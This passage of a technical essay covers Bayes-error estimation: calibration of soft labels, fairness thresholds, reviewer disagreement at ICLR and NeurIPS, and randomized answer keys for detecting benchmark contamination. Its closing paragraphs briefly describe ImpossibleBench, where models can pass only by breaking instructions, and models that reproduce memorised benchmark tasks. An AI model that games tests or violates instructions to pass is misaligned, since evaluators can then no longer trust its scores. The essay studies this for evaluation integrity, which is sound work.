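The 0.83 for 25 bins on Fashion-MNIST probably comes from a single bin that mixes the two groups. The groups are equally large, so the boundary between them runs through the middle of the thirteenth bin. That bin holds 4% of the images, about half from each group, and adds 2 percentage points to the estimate even if the groups are perfectly separable. As FeeBee's noise increases from none to complete, this error shrinks steadily to zero, so it averages about one point, close to the score in the table. With 10, 50 or 100 bins, the boundary falls between two bins. On CIFAR-10, where 40% of the images aren't animals,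 the boundary falls between the tenth and eleventh of 25 bins, and 25 bins had the best score.

Beta calibration did badly on most of the data sets, although restricted versions with fewer parameters were sometimes the best, as on MNLI. It also did badly on the simulated votes, even though the researchers had chosen a distortion that its curve can undo exactly. This is probably because it uses the logarithms of the soft label and of one minus the soft label. When a vote is unanimous, one of these logarithms is infinite, so the software has to substitute an extreme value, and such values can dominate the fit. This would explain why the method worked when the simulated soft labels contained no voting noise, and why it did well on averaged review scores, which should rarely reach either end of the scale.

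### Errors in the hard labels

Mistakes in the original hard labels carry over into the estimate, as FeeBee's added noise does. When 10% of the labels in the made-up task are flipped at random, the isotonic estimate converges to 24.8%, the Bayes error for the flipped labels, even if the soft labels are the exact posteriors.

Improving the soft labels doesn't help. Someone who knows the flip rates can apply the correction described earlier to each calibrated value before putting it into the plug-in formula.

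On easy tasks, a few wrong labels can make up most of the estimated Bayes error. With 10,000 inputs, each wrong label on an otherwise clear input can add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate. Twenty could add 0.2 points, four times the Vision Transformer's error on CIFAR-10.

### Balanced error and AUC

The error rate can be a poor measure when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 1%. Its balanced error rate, the average of the error rates within the two classes, is 50%. In their September 2026 paper, Ushio and colleagues estimate the lowest balanced error rate that any classifier could reach. Write θ for the overall share of class 1. The optimum is

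½ E[min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))].

The balanced error rate gives each class the same total weight, so a mistake on a member of the rarer class adds more to the error rate. The best threshold is therefore the share θ instead of 1/2. In the made-up task, θ is 0.635 and the best classifier outputs 1 only for the 0.95 group. It misses 25.2% of the true 1s and wrongly outputs 1 for 6.8% of the true 0s, so the lowest balanced error rate is 16.0%.

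They do the same for the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random input from class 1 than to a random input from class 0, with ties counting as half. For two independent inputs with posteriors η and η′, the best possible value is

1 − E[min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))] / (2θ(1 − θ)),

or 87.9% in the made-up task. Computing it seems to require every pair of inputs, but sorting the soft labels first reduces the work to roughly the time needed for sorting.

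If the soft labels are corrupted, the researchers again apply isotonic calibration. They estimate θ as the share of 1s among the hard labels, which always equals the average of the calibrated values. In the eight-input example, both are 1/2. The error bounds contain the same n^(−1/3) term as before, multiplied by 1/min(θ, 1 − θ) for the balanced error rate and by 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for the AUC. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, both factors are about 100.

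In a simulation with 10,000 points, 20% of them in class 1, the calibrated estimates were close to the true optimum for both measures, whether the soft labels were underconfident or overconfident. The uncalibrated estimates were off by about ten times the width of the confidence intervals.

In the version of FeeBee that Ushio and colleagues built for these measures, random labels replace the original ones with probability ν. If θ′ is the new share of 1s and t is the original optimal balanced error rate, their formula for the new optimum can be rewritten as

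½ − (1 − ν) × (θ(1 − θ) / (θ′(1 − θ′))) × (½ − t).

For the made-up task with ν = 0.2 and replacement labels split equally between 0 and 1, the optimum rises from 16.0% to 23.6%. The same formula works for one minus the optimal AUC. If the replacement labels have the same share of 1s as the data, θ′ equals θ and the middle factor disappears.

The paper acknowledges that its model of corruption is simple. The model doesn't cover distortions that depend on the input in arbitrary ways, and the paper leaves extensions to more than two classes for future work.

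### False positive rates

For some purposes, false positives and false negatives need separate estimates. The false positive rate of the Bayes classifier is the share of true 0s for which it outputs 1. Jeong and colleagues estimate this rate by adding up 1 − η over the inputs whose posterior η is at least 1/2, then dividing by the number of inputs times the overall share of class 0. The estimator is unbiased and consistent if the soft labels are exact and the class share is known.

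The false positive rate is less stable than the Bayes error. In the made-up task, the false positive rate is 34.2% if the classifier outputs 1 for the coin-toss inputs and 6.8% if it outputs 0, although both choices give a Bayes error of 18.5%. Small errors in soft labels near 1/2 can therefore change the estimated false positive rate substantially.

If the class share is unknown, Jeong and colleagues estimate the share of class 0 by the fraction of inputs with a posterior below 1/2. Ushio and colleagues point out that these are different quantities. For example, if every posterior is 1/2, the method estimates that all inputs belong to class 1. In the made-up task, it estimates the share of class 0 at 30% instead of 36.5%, which raises the estimated false positive rate from 34.2% to 41.7%. The proof of consistency in the 2024 paper assumes that the two quantities are equal. Averaging 1 −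 η over all inputs gives the correct share and is just as easy.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Fairness requirements can also move the best threshold away from 1/2. Sharma and colleagues consider two in a November 2026 paper. Demographic parity requires a classifier to output 1 for nearly the same share of each demographic group. Equal opportunity requires it to output 1 for nearly the same share of each group's members whose true label is 1. Under either requirement, the most accurate classifier has a separate threshold for each group.

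For demographic parity, the thresholds are 1/2 plus λ/(2π) in one group and 1/2 minus λ/(2π) in the other, where π is the group's share of the population and λ controls the strength of the correction. For two equally large groups and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. With λ = 0 there is no correction, and the lowest error rate is the ordinary Bayes error.

If α is the threshold for an input's group, the average cost that the best classifier minimises is

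E[min((1 − α)η, α(1 − η))].

At α = 1/2, this is half the Bayes error. With known thresholds and exact soft labels, averaging the same expression over a sample gives a consistent estimate. In practice, the thresholds depend on the group sizes or on how common class 1 is in each group, which Sharma and colleagues estimate from one part of the data. They use the rest to estimate the error rate and the remaining unfairness. Errors in the estimated thresholds bias the results, and the bound on this bias grows with λ and shrinks as more data is used for the thresholds. Repeating the calculation for different values of λ gives the lowest error rate for each level of unfairness.

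The researchers tested the method on simulated data, CIFAR-10H and Adult, an income data set. Their curves were below those of almost all the competing algorithms and varied least between runs. The exception was MIFPO, which optimises a different lower bound and often gave even lower values for demographic parity. Overconfident soft labels would also lower a curve, so a low curve alone is not evidence of accuracy. This is a particular concern for Adult, where the soft labels came from a logistic regression model.

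The guarantees assume exact soft labels, and Sharma and colleagues leave order-preserving distortions for future work. Isotonic calibration is a natural candidate for correcting them, but one calibration for the whole population may not be enough. If doctors are more cautious about diagnosing women than men, for example, their confidence may rank patients correctly within each group but not across the two. Each group would then need its own calibration and enough hard labels to fit it.

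## Accepting or rejecting papers: an estimate without a true answer

Conference reviewers' scores look like corrupted soft labels that calibration can repair. They rank papers from bad to good but aren't probabilities, and each paper also has a hard label, the final decision. Ishida and colleagues, and later Ushio and colleagues, used such scores to estimate a Bayes error for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. But nobody keeps a record, separate from the decisions, of which papers deserved to get in, so it is hard to say what the estimate measures.

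### From scores to probabilities

ICLR reviewers score each paper and rate their own confidence. Ishida and colleagues took the reviews from 2017 to 2023, dropped papers without a decision, and averaged each paper's scores with the confidence ratings as weights. For example, scores of 8, 5 and 5 with confidences of 5, 3 and 2 have a weighted average of 6.5, compared with an unweighted average of 6.

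They then turned the averages into probabilities of acceptance with Platt scaling, fitted to the final decisions. Its curve can be written as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(s − t))),

where s is the average score, t is the score at which acceptance is a coin toss, and a is the steepness. These probabilities went into the plug-in formula.

Papers close to t account for nearly all of the result. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) fitted a similar curve to 28,476 ICLR papers and found a steepness of about 3.4 per point of score. At that steepness, a paper half a point from t contributes 16%, a paper one point away 3%, and a paper two points away almost nothing.

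The table gives the yearly estimates of Ishida and colleagues, with the scores that Huang found reviewers using in each year.

| Year | Estimated Bayes error | 95% interval | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.8% | ±1.0 | 1 to 10 |
| 2018 | 8.7% | ±0.9 | 1 to 10 |
| 2019 | 7.9% | ±0.7 | 1 to 10 |
| 2020 | 8.8% | ±0.5 | 1, 3, 6, 8 |
| 2021 | 9.3% | ±0.5 | 1 to 10 |
| 2022 | 9.6% | ±0.5 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
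| 2023 | 8.0% | ±0.4 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |

For comparison, a rule that rejected every paper would have been wrong about 40.5% of decisions in 2017 and 32.9% in 2021.

Ishida and colleagues describe the estimates as fairly stable, but the difference between 2017 and 2022 is too large to be due to chance. The rating scale changed twice after 2019, not counting a one-year return to the old scale, and the share of accepted papers changed too, so the difference need not mean that papers became harder to judge. Withdrawals also affect the estimate, because authors who get low scores often withdraw, which removes papers whose rejection was easy to predict. According to Huang, the share of papers withdrawn had reached a quarter by 2025. If all of those were certain rejections, including them would lower an estimate of 8% to 6%.

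### The isotonic estimates

Ushio and colleagues extended the data to 2025, for a total of 32,829 papers, and replaced Platt scaling with isotonic calibration and several alternatives. They rescaled the average scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treated them as corrupted soft labels. The scores must be calibrated because rescaling does not turn them into probabilities. For example, an average score of 5 becomes 0.44, which would mean nearly even odds of acceptance, even if the conference rejected almost every paper with that score.

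They estimated the Bayes error for each year and for all years together, but published the results only as bar charts, without numbers to compare with the table above. As the previous section showed, an isotonic estimate equals the lowest error rate of any single cut-off on the scores. The combined estimate must use one cut-off for all years, while each yearly estimate can use its own. The combined estimate therefore can't be lower than the average of the yearly ones, weighted by the number of papers. It will be higher if the best cut-off changed between years, which it probably did, since there were three rating scales in nine years.

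The FeeBee scores that Ushio and colleagues report for each year mostly reflect the number of papers. With isotonic calibration, the estimates fell outside the bounds by an average of 0.51 percentage points in 2017, when ICLR had 489 submissions, but by only 0.02 in 2025, when it had 11,663. With 489 papers and completely random labels, the best cut-off appears, by luck alone, about 3.5 points better than guessing, so the estimate falls below the lower bound at high noise levels. In 2017, histogram binning with 100 bins, or about five papers per bin, was off by 2.9 points, while Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, was off by 0.14. The simpler curve used by Ishida and colleagues was therefore probably a good choice for a single early year.

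### Predicting a decision from its own scores

For their estimate, Ishida and colleagues assume that the area chair (the senior researcher who makes the decision) accepts a paper with a probability set by the reviewers' scores. They consider this realistic because area chairs usually follow very high or very low scores but may accept or reject borderline papers.

Under this assumption, the input is the average score and the label is the decision, so the Bayes error is the lowest error rate of any rule that predicts decisions from average scores. Someone with more of the record, such as the text of the reviews or the area chair's comments, could use it to predict some of the borderline decisions and achieve a lower error rate.

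The scores also influence the decision, which makes it easier to predict from them. Huang points out that the public scores are the final ones, given after authors have replied and reviewers have seen each other's opinions. Any reviewer who moved towards the emerging consensus made the decision easier to predict.

Suppose reviewers chose their scores by rolling dice, and area chairs accepted every paper with an average above 6. The estimated Bayes error would be zero, even though the decisions would have nothing to do with the papers. Now suppose area chairs read the papers carefully and overruled the reviewers whenever the scores misjudged a paper. The decisions would be much better, but the estimate would be much higher. A low estimate shows that area chairs followed the scores, which is good only if the scores reflect the quality of the papers.

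### The ideal reviewer

Ushio and colleagues interpret the Bayes error of ICLR reviewing more ambitiously, as the probability that "the ideal, most competent possible reviewer" rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one.

This reading needs papers labelled good or bad, but the data label them only as accepted or rejected. The same scores and decisions, and so the same estimate, could arise if every decision were correct or if half the accepted papers were bad. No calculation from these data can therefore give the rate at which reviewers misjudge papers. One could look for an outside measure of merit, such as citations. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, traced 680 papers it had rejected and collected their citation counts for *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). But citations also depend on how fashionable a topic is and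 how well known the authors are.

A weaker interpretation leaves out merit and treats the estimate as the error rate of an ideal reader predicting ICLR's decision from the paper alone. The decisions are then the right labels, but isotonic calibration requires random errors in the scores to be independent of the decision given the posterior. They are not independent here, because a paper that happens to get three generous reviewers has both a higher score and a better chance of acceptance. The scores therefore contain information about which reviewers the paper drew, which nobody can learn from reading it, so the estimate is probably too low.

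### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on which reviewers it gets. In 2014 it had 1,678 submissions. *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2021) describes how the organisers split the programme committee at random into two halves and assigned the same 170 papers, about a tenth of the total, to both. Four of these papers dropped out before review.

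The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. The organisers again chose 10% of papers uniformly at random (NeurIPS, 2021). The full analysis, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) by Beygelzimer and colleagues, found disagreement on 23% of papers.

The 2014 counts below come from *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024), and the 2021 counts follow from totals that Huang quotes. The last four rows are calculated from these counts.

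| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Both reject | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement, D | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Lower bound on the Bayes error | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Error of always predicting rejection | 26.2% | 22.7% |

The two committees agreed on 77% of papers in 2021. This is better than chance, but two committees that each reject most papers would agree on most of them even if they chose at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half.

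To get a Bayes error from these numbers, take the paper as the input and the two committees' decisions as two labels for it. As with two votes per input, D then estimates the limiting error rate of the one-neighbour rule. By the Cover–Hart inequality, the Bayes error for predicting a committee's decision from the paper lies between

(1 − √(1 − 2D))/2 and D.

For 2021 this gives 13.3% to 23.0%, assuming that the committees decided independently.

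The upper end is slightly too high, since anyone can achieve an error of 22.7% by predicting that every paper will be rejected. These counts cannot narrow the range further. They fit a conference in which 45% of papers have a 50% chance of acceptance and the rest have none. The Bayes error is then 22.7%, and even a perfect reader can do no better than always predict rejection. The counts fit equally well if 13% of papers have an 87% chance of acceptance and all others have a 13% chance, which gives a Bayes error of 13.3%. A third committee would distinguish the two cases, because of the papers that both earlier committees accepted, it would accept half in the first case and 77% in the second.

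Random error has little effect on the estimate. Huang gives a 95% interval of 20.2% to 25.8% for the 2021 disagreement rate, and even 20.2% implies a Bayes error of at least 11.4%.

If every paper either merits acceptance or doesn't, one of the two committees is wrong whenever they disagree. The 2021 committees must then have misjudged an average of at least 11.5% of the papers, which is half of D. The experiments give no useful upper limit, because two committees can agree and both be wrong.

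### Why the two ranges differ

Ishida and colleagues' estimates of the Bayes error for ICLR are all below 10%, while the NeurIPS experiments put it above 13%. The results are compatible because the inputs differ. At NeurIPS, the predictor has the paper but does not know who will review it, whereas in the ICLR estimates the reviewers have already given their scores.

In an extreme case, the values can be far apart. Suppose every paper is borderline, so that its average score is equally likely to fall above or below the line, and area chairs follow the average 95% of the time. Someone who sees the scores can then predict the decision with an error of 5%, while someone who sees only the paper has an error of 50%, and two committees disagree half the time. The order would be reversed if area chairs ignored bad reviews and all reached the same verdict on a paper, because the committees would always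 agree but the scores would predict decisions poorly.

They are also different conferences, but Huang obtained a similar gap within ICLR. He modelled each score as the paper's quality, which is the same for all its reviewers, plus a random error for each reviewer, rounded to the rating scale. Quality accounts for 38% to 58% of the variation, depending on the year. (For NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation was subjective.) Huang then simulated two sets of reviewers for each paper and applied the fitted decision curve to both.

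The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. By the same formula, even 20% implies a Bayes error of at least 11.3% for someone who knows a paper's shared quality but not its reviewers. But in this simulation, a committee accepts a paper exactly when the fitted probability is at least 1/2, so someone who knows the scores can predict the decision without error. All of the disagreement comes from the reviewers. When Huang also made the decision random, the disagreement rate for four reviewers rose only from 21.9% to 25.7%.

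The real disagreement is probably higher than the 21.9% in the main simulation. Huang puts it at 26.6% for the NeurIPS 2021 papers that reached a decision. Reviewers move closer together when they discuss a paper, and the model wrongly counts this as agreement about quality. If 26.6% is right, the lower bound on the Bayes error is 15.8%. This bound is fairer to compare with the ICLR estimates, which also leave out withdrawn papers.

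The yearly ICLR estimates also do not show whether reviewing has become more random. To test this, Huang held the number of reviewers at two and found that simulated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year from 2017 to 2025. Including withdrawn papers reduced the rise to 0.21 points a year, which could be due to chance.

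## A benchmark with a ceiling set on purpose

In all the cases so far, researchers had to infer posteriors from existing labels, but the makers of a new test can set the posteriors themselves. One reason to do so, which Ushio and colleagues credit to a 2026 paper by Ishida and co-authors, is that knowing the best achievable performance can help detect data contamination. Contamination means that test questions or their answers have ended up in a model's training data.

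The proposal is to rewrite each question in a language model benchmark so that it has several equally correct answers, then pick one at random as the published key. A model that has never seen the key cannot know which answer was picked, so its best possible expected score is known in advance.

### How a random key fixes the Bayes error

If a question's answer is 18, the rewritten version could ask the model to add either 1 or 2 to it. Both 19 and 20 are then correct, and a coin toss decides which one goes into the answer key. Publishing 19 doesn't reveal the original answer, which could be 17 or 18.

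Here the question is the input and the published answer is the label. Each of the two correct answers has a posterior of 1/2, so the Bayes error is 50% and the highest expected score, or ceiling, is also 50%. With k equally likely correct answers per question, the ceiling is 1/k.

Adding uniform noise to an existing data set raises the Bayes error by a known amount from an unknown starting value. With a random key, the starting value doesn't matter, because any answer from a model that hasn't seen the key has at most a 1/k chance of matching it. If the question writer made a mistake and 20 is wrong, the scores of such models will fall, but the ceiling holds.

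Each question needs its own random draw. If the writer instead chose by hand and picked the smaller number 60% of the time, a model that always gave the smaller number would score 60% without having seen anything. The grader must also reject replies that give both answers.

### When a score is too high

With 1,000 questions and two correct answers per question, a clean model that solves every question matches 500 keys on average. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% is about 3.2 standard errors above the ceiling. The exact probability of 550 or more matches is 0.09%, and it is lower for a clean model that solves fewer questions.

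Few contamination tests can give such a number, as Zhang, Das and colleagues explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). The usual tests look for suspicious behaviour, such as a model assigning an unusually high probability to a text. To find out how often a clean model would behave that way, outsiders would have to retrain the model without the text, which they can't do.

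Zhang and colleagues prove that a random choice solves the problem. If someone picks an item at random from a set, independently of the model, the chance that it ranks in the model's top 1% is at most 1%. The 1,000 coin tosses pick one key from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, and any fixed set of answers scores 55% or more on at most 0.09% of them. The calculation needs no assumptions about how the developer trained the model.

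The test requires the model to be independent of the key, and a developer can violate this condition without training on the benchmark. Suppose a company builds 20 clean versions of a model, each of which solves every question but chooses differently between the correct answers. If the company releases the version that scores best on the published key, that version's expected score is about 53%, which is high enough to fail a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

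The key can also spread after publication. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a text influences other texts, which a model may then learn from. For example, a model can pick up a benchmark's answers from a forum where people quote them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) adds that a model with web access may find the answers during the test. A score above the ceiling is therefore strong evidence that the key influenced the result, but it doesn't show how. This limitation matters in a lawsuit over training data, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the score.

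A related method, *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has done well in experiments. It adds questions containing unusual phrases to a benchmark and links each phrase to a randomly chosen answer option. With eight phrases and ten options, a clean model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each link and less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching seven or more.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on a version of the MMLU-Pro benchmark prepared in this way. The contaminated models matched seven or eight links, while the clean ones matched none or one. A single phrase would not have been enough to tell them apart, because in the one-phrase experiment two of the five clean models happened to match. The contaminated models had just made a full pass through the test set, which is more exposure than a few copies in a huge training corpus would give. The linked answers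 are also usually wrong, so those questions can't measure ability, whereas with a random key every question can both measure ability and help detect contamination.

### A contaminated model can stay below the ceiling

A model that truly solves 80% of the questions scores 40% on a benchmark with two correct answers. Now suppose it has memorised a share f of the published answers and always uses them. Its expected score is

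f + (1 − f) × 0.4,

which reaches 50% only when f is one sixth. In general, a model that solves a share s of the questions must memorise more than (1 − s)/(k − s) of the answers before its expected score passes the ceiling. For a model that solves half the questions, that is a third of the answers when k = 2.

Giving each question more correct answers makes the test more sensitive, but the score then measures ability less precisely. The table shows this for a benchmark of 1,000 questions and a model that solves 80% of them. The detection column assumes a false-positive rate of at most about 5%. Estimated ability is the score multiplied by the number of correct answers per question, and the last column gives its standard error, which would be 1.3 points with an ordinary answer key.

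| Correct answers per question | Ceiling | Share memorised when the expected score reaches the ceiling | Share memorised for an 80% chance of detection | Standard error of estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16.7% | 23% | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 10% | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 10% | 2.2% | 5% | 8.6 points |

Memorisation is much harder to detect on a small benchmark. With 30 questions and two correct answers each, a score has to reach 20 out of 30 to be suspicious at the 5% level. A model that solves 80% of the questions would have to memorise about half the answer key to have an 80% chance of reaching that score.

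A model can also train on a question without memorising its answer. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on ordinary MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy on those questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%. A model that matched 47.5% of the answer keys on a benchmark with a 50% ceiling would appear uncontaminated, even if it had trained on every question.

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways contamination can inflate a score. Two are exposure to the test items themselves and finding answers during the run. In the other three, a model may have learned from the documents behind the questions, from later reports of how an event turned out, or from many questions of the same pattern. These three can raise the share of questions a model solves, but they don't reveal which correct answer the coin toss picked. Leaked original answers don't reveal it either. A model that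 has memorised only that the original answer was 18 will give 19 or 20 and match the key half the time.

### Using all the correct answers

The benchmark's makers can run a more sensitive test because they know all the correct answers, not just the published ones. They can take only the questions the model answered correctly and count how many of its answers match the published ones. If each question has two correct answers, each of a clean model's correct answers has a 50% chance of matching, however many questions the model can solve.

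A model that solves 80% of 1,000 questions and has memorised one sixth of the key scores 50% overall, which raises no suspicion. But it answers about 833 questions correctly and matches the key on 500 of them, whereas a model with as many correct answers and no memorised key would match about 417. The difference is 5.8 standard errors.

This test has an 80% chance of detection when the model has memorised about 7% of the key, compared with 23% for the ceiling test. The improvement is larger for weak models. For one that solves 20% of the questions, the requirement falls from 48% to about 4%. These figures follow from the coin tosses and assume that the model always uses the answers it has memorised. The drawback is that outsiders must trust the makers' count, since publishing all the correct answers would reveal the original ones.

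### What "no evidence" means

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, object to reports that a test found no evidence of contamination. Such a result can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test had little power, which is its chance of detecting contamination that is present. They show that detectability depends on

α × e × √m,

where α is the share of questions the model saw in training, m is the number of questions tested, and e is the signal strength. This is the difference between the average result on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation on unseen ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, an 80% chance of detection requires roughly

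m = (2.49/(α × e))².

For a perfect solver on a benchmark with two correct answers per question, e is 1 if the solver has memorized every published answer it was exposed to. Detecting exposure to 5% of the questions then takes about 2,500 questions. If the solver has memorized the published answer for only half of the questions it was exposed to, and picks at random between the correct answers for the rest, e falls to 0.5 and the number of questions needed rises to about 10,000.

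The formula can overestimate power. Shihab and colleagues measured signal strength on nine sets of texts and models that passed their checks, and used the formula to plan tests with 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. They suspect that the formula's bell-curve approximation fails at the small sample sizes it recommended. Simulating the test itself gave a usable plan in eight of the nine cases, with power between 78.5% and 92%. For a random key, the false-positive rate can be calculated without the approximation, because the number of matches has a known distribution. The power still depends on how often models recall what they have seen, which the design can't determine.

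Their experiments suggest that this depends on the form of exposure. They continued training a small language model on text that included four copies of each test item. The signal was strongest for exact copies, weaker for paraphrases and weaker still for copies with scrambled word order. Exposure to the answers alone had no measurable effect. But they measured the probability the model assigned to the text, not whether its answers matched a key, so the results may not hold for benchmarks scored that way.

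### Finding something to compare with

Most contamination tests also need a set of texts that the model has certainly not seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method often worked when it had unseen texts of exactly the same kind, but it could mistake ordinary differences between the two sets of texts for contamination. Another generated its own comparison texts, but a benchmark was too small to train the generator well. The third flagged every set of texts in one experiment, including those the models had never seen.

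Even a reasonable comparison can add a lot of uncertainty. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, looked for signs of familiarity in models' internal activations and corrected for differences between the two sets of texts. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, apparently strong evidence of contamination, but allowing for the uncertainty in the correction raised it to 0.0745. A random key avoids this problem because it compares the published answers with the correct answers that the coin toss left out, which differ from them only by chance.

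Makers could instead publish a random half of their questions and keep the rest secret. As Braun notes, random assignment makes the two halves exactly comparable. But comparing scores on the halves reveals memorisation only on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. If each half has 500 questions and a model can solve 80% of them without memorisation, it would have to memorise about 31% of the published half for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting this.

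Both designs have to be in place before publication. Rewriting an old benchmark with a random key can show whether later models memorise the new key, but not whether they had already learned the old answers.

How much this matters depends on what people use the scores for. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination mostly raised their scores by similar amounts, so someone choosing between those models could usually still rely on the ranking. But Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that the effect depends on a model's size and can change the order. A ranking also doesn't help a customer who needs to know whether a model really solves 80% of the questions.

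### Ceilings that people have estimated

The argument is much harder to make when the ceiling rests on human judgement, as in OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name that wasn't in the task description. If all 82 or so faulty tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be about 84%.

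GPT-5.2 then solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. This alone didn't show that the model had memorised them, just as a Vision Transformer's error below the CIFAR-10H estimate didn't show that it had memorised the test set. OpenAI's judgement could have been wrong. But OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of the tasks or their solutions from memory.

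A ceiling of zero can avoid this ambiguity. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions.

On SWE-bench Verified, comparing total scores with the estimated ceiling would not have revealed contamination. The best score at the time was 80.9%, about three points below the ceiling, although every model OpenAI probed had seen at least some of the tasks.
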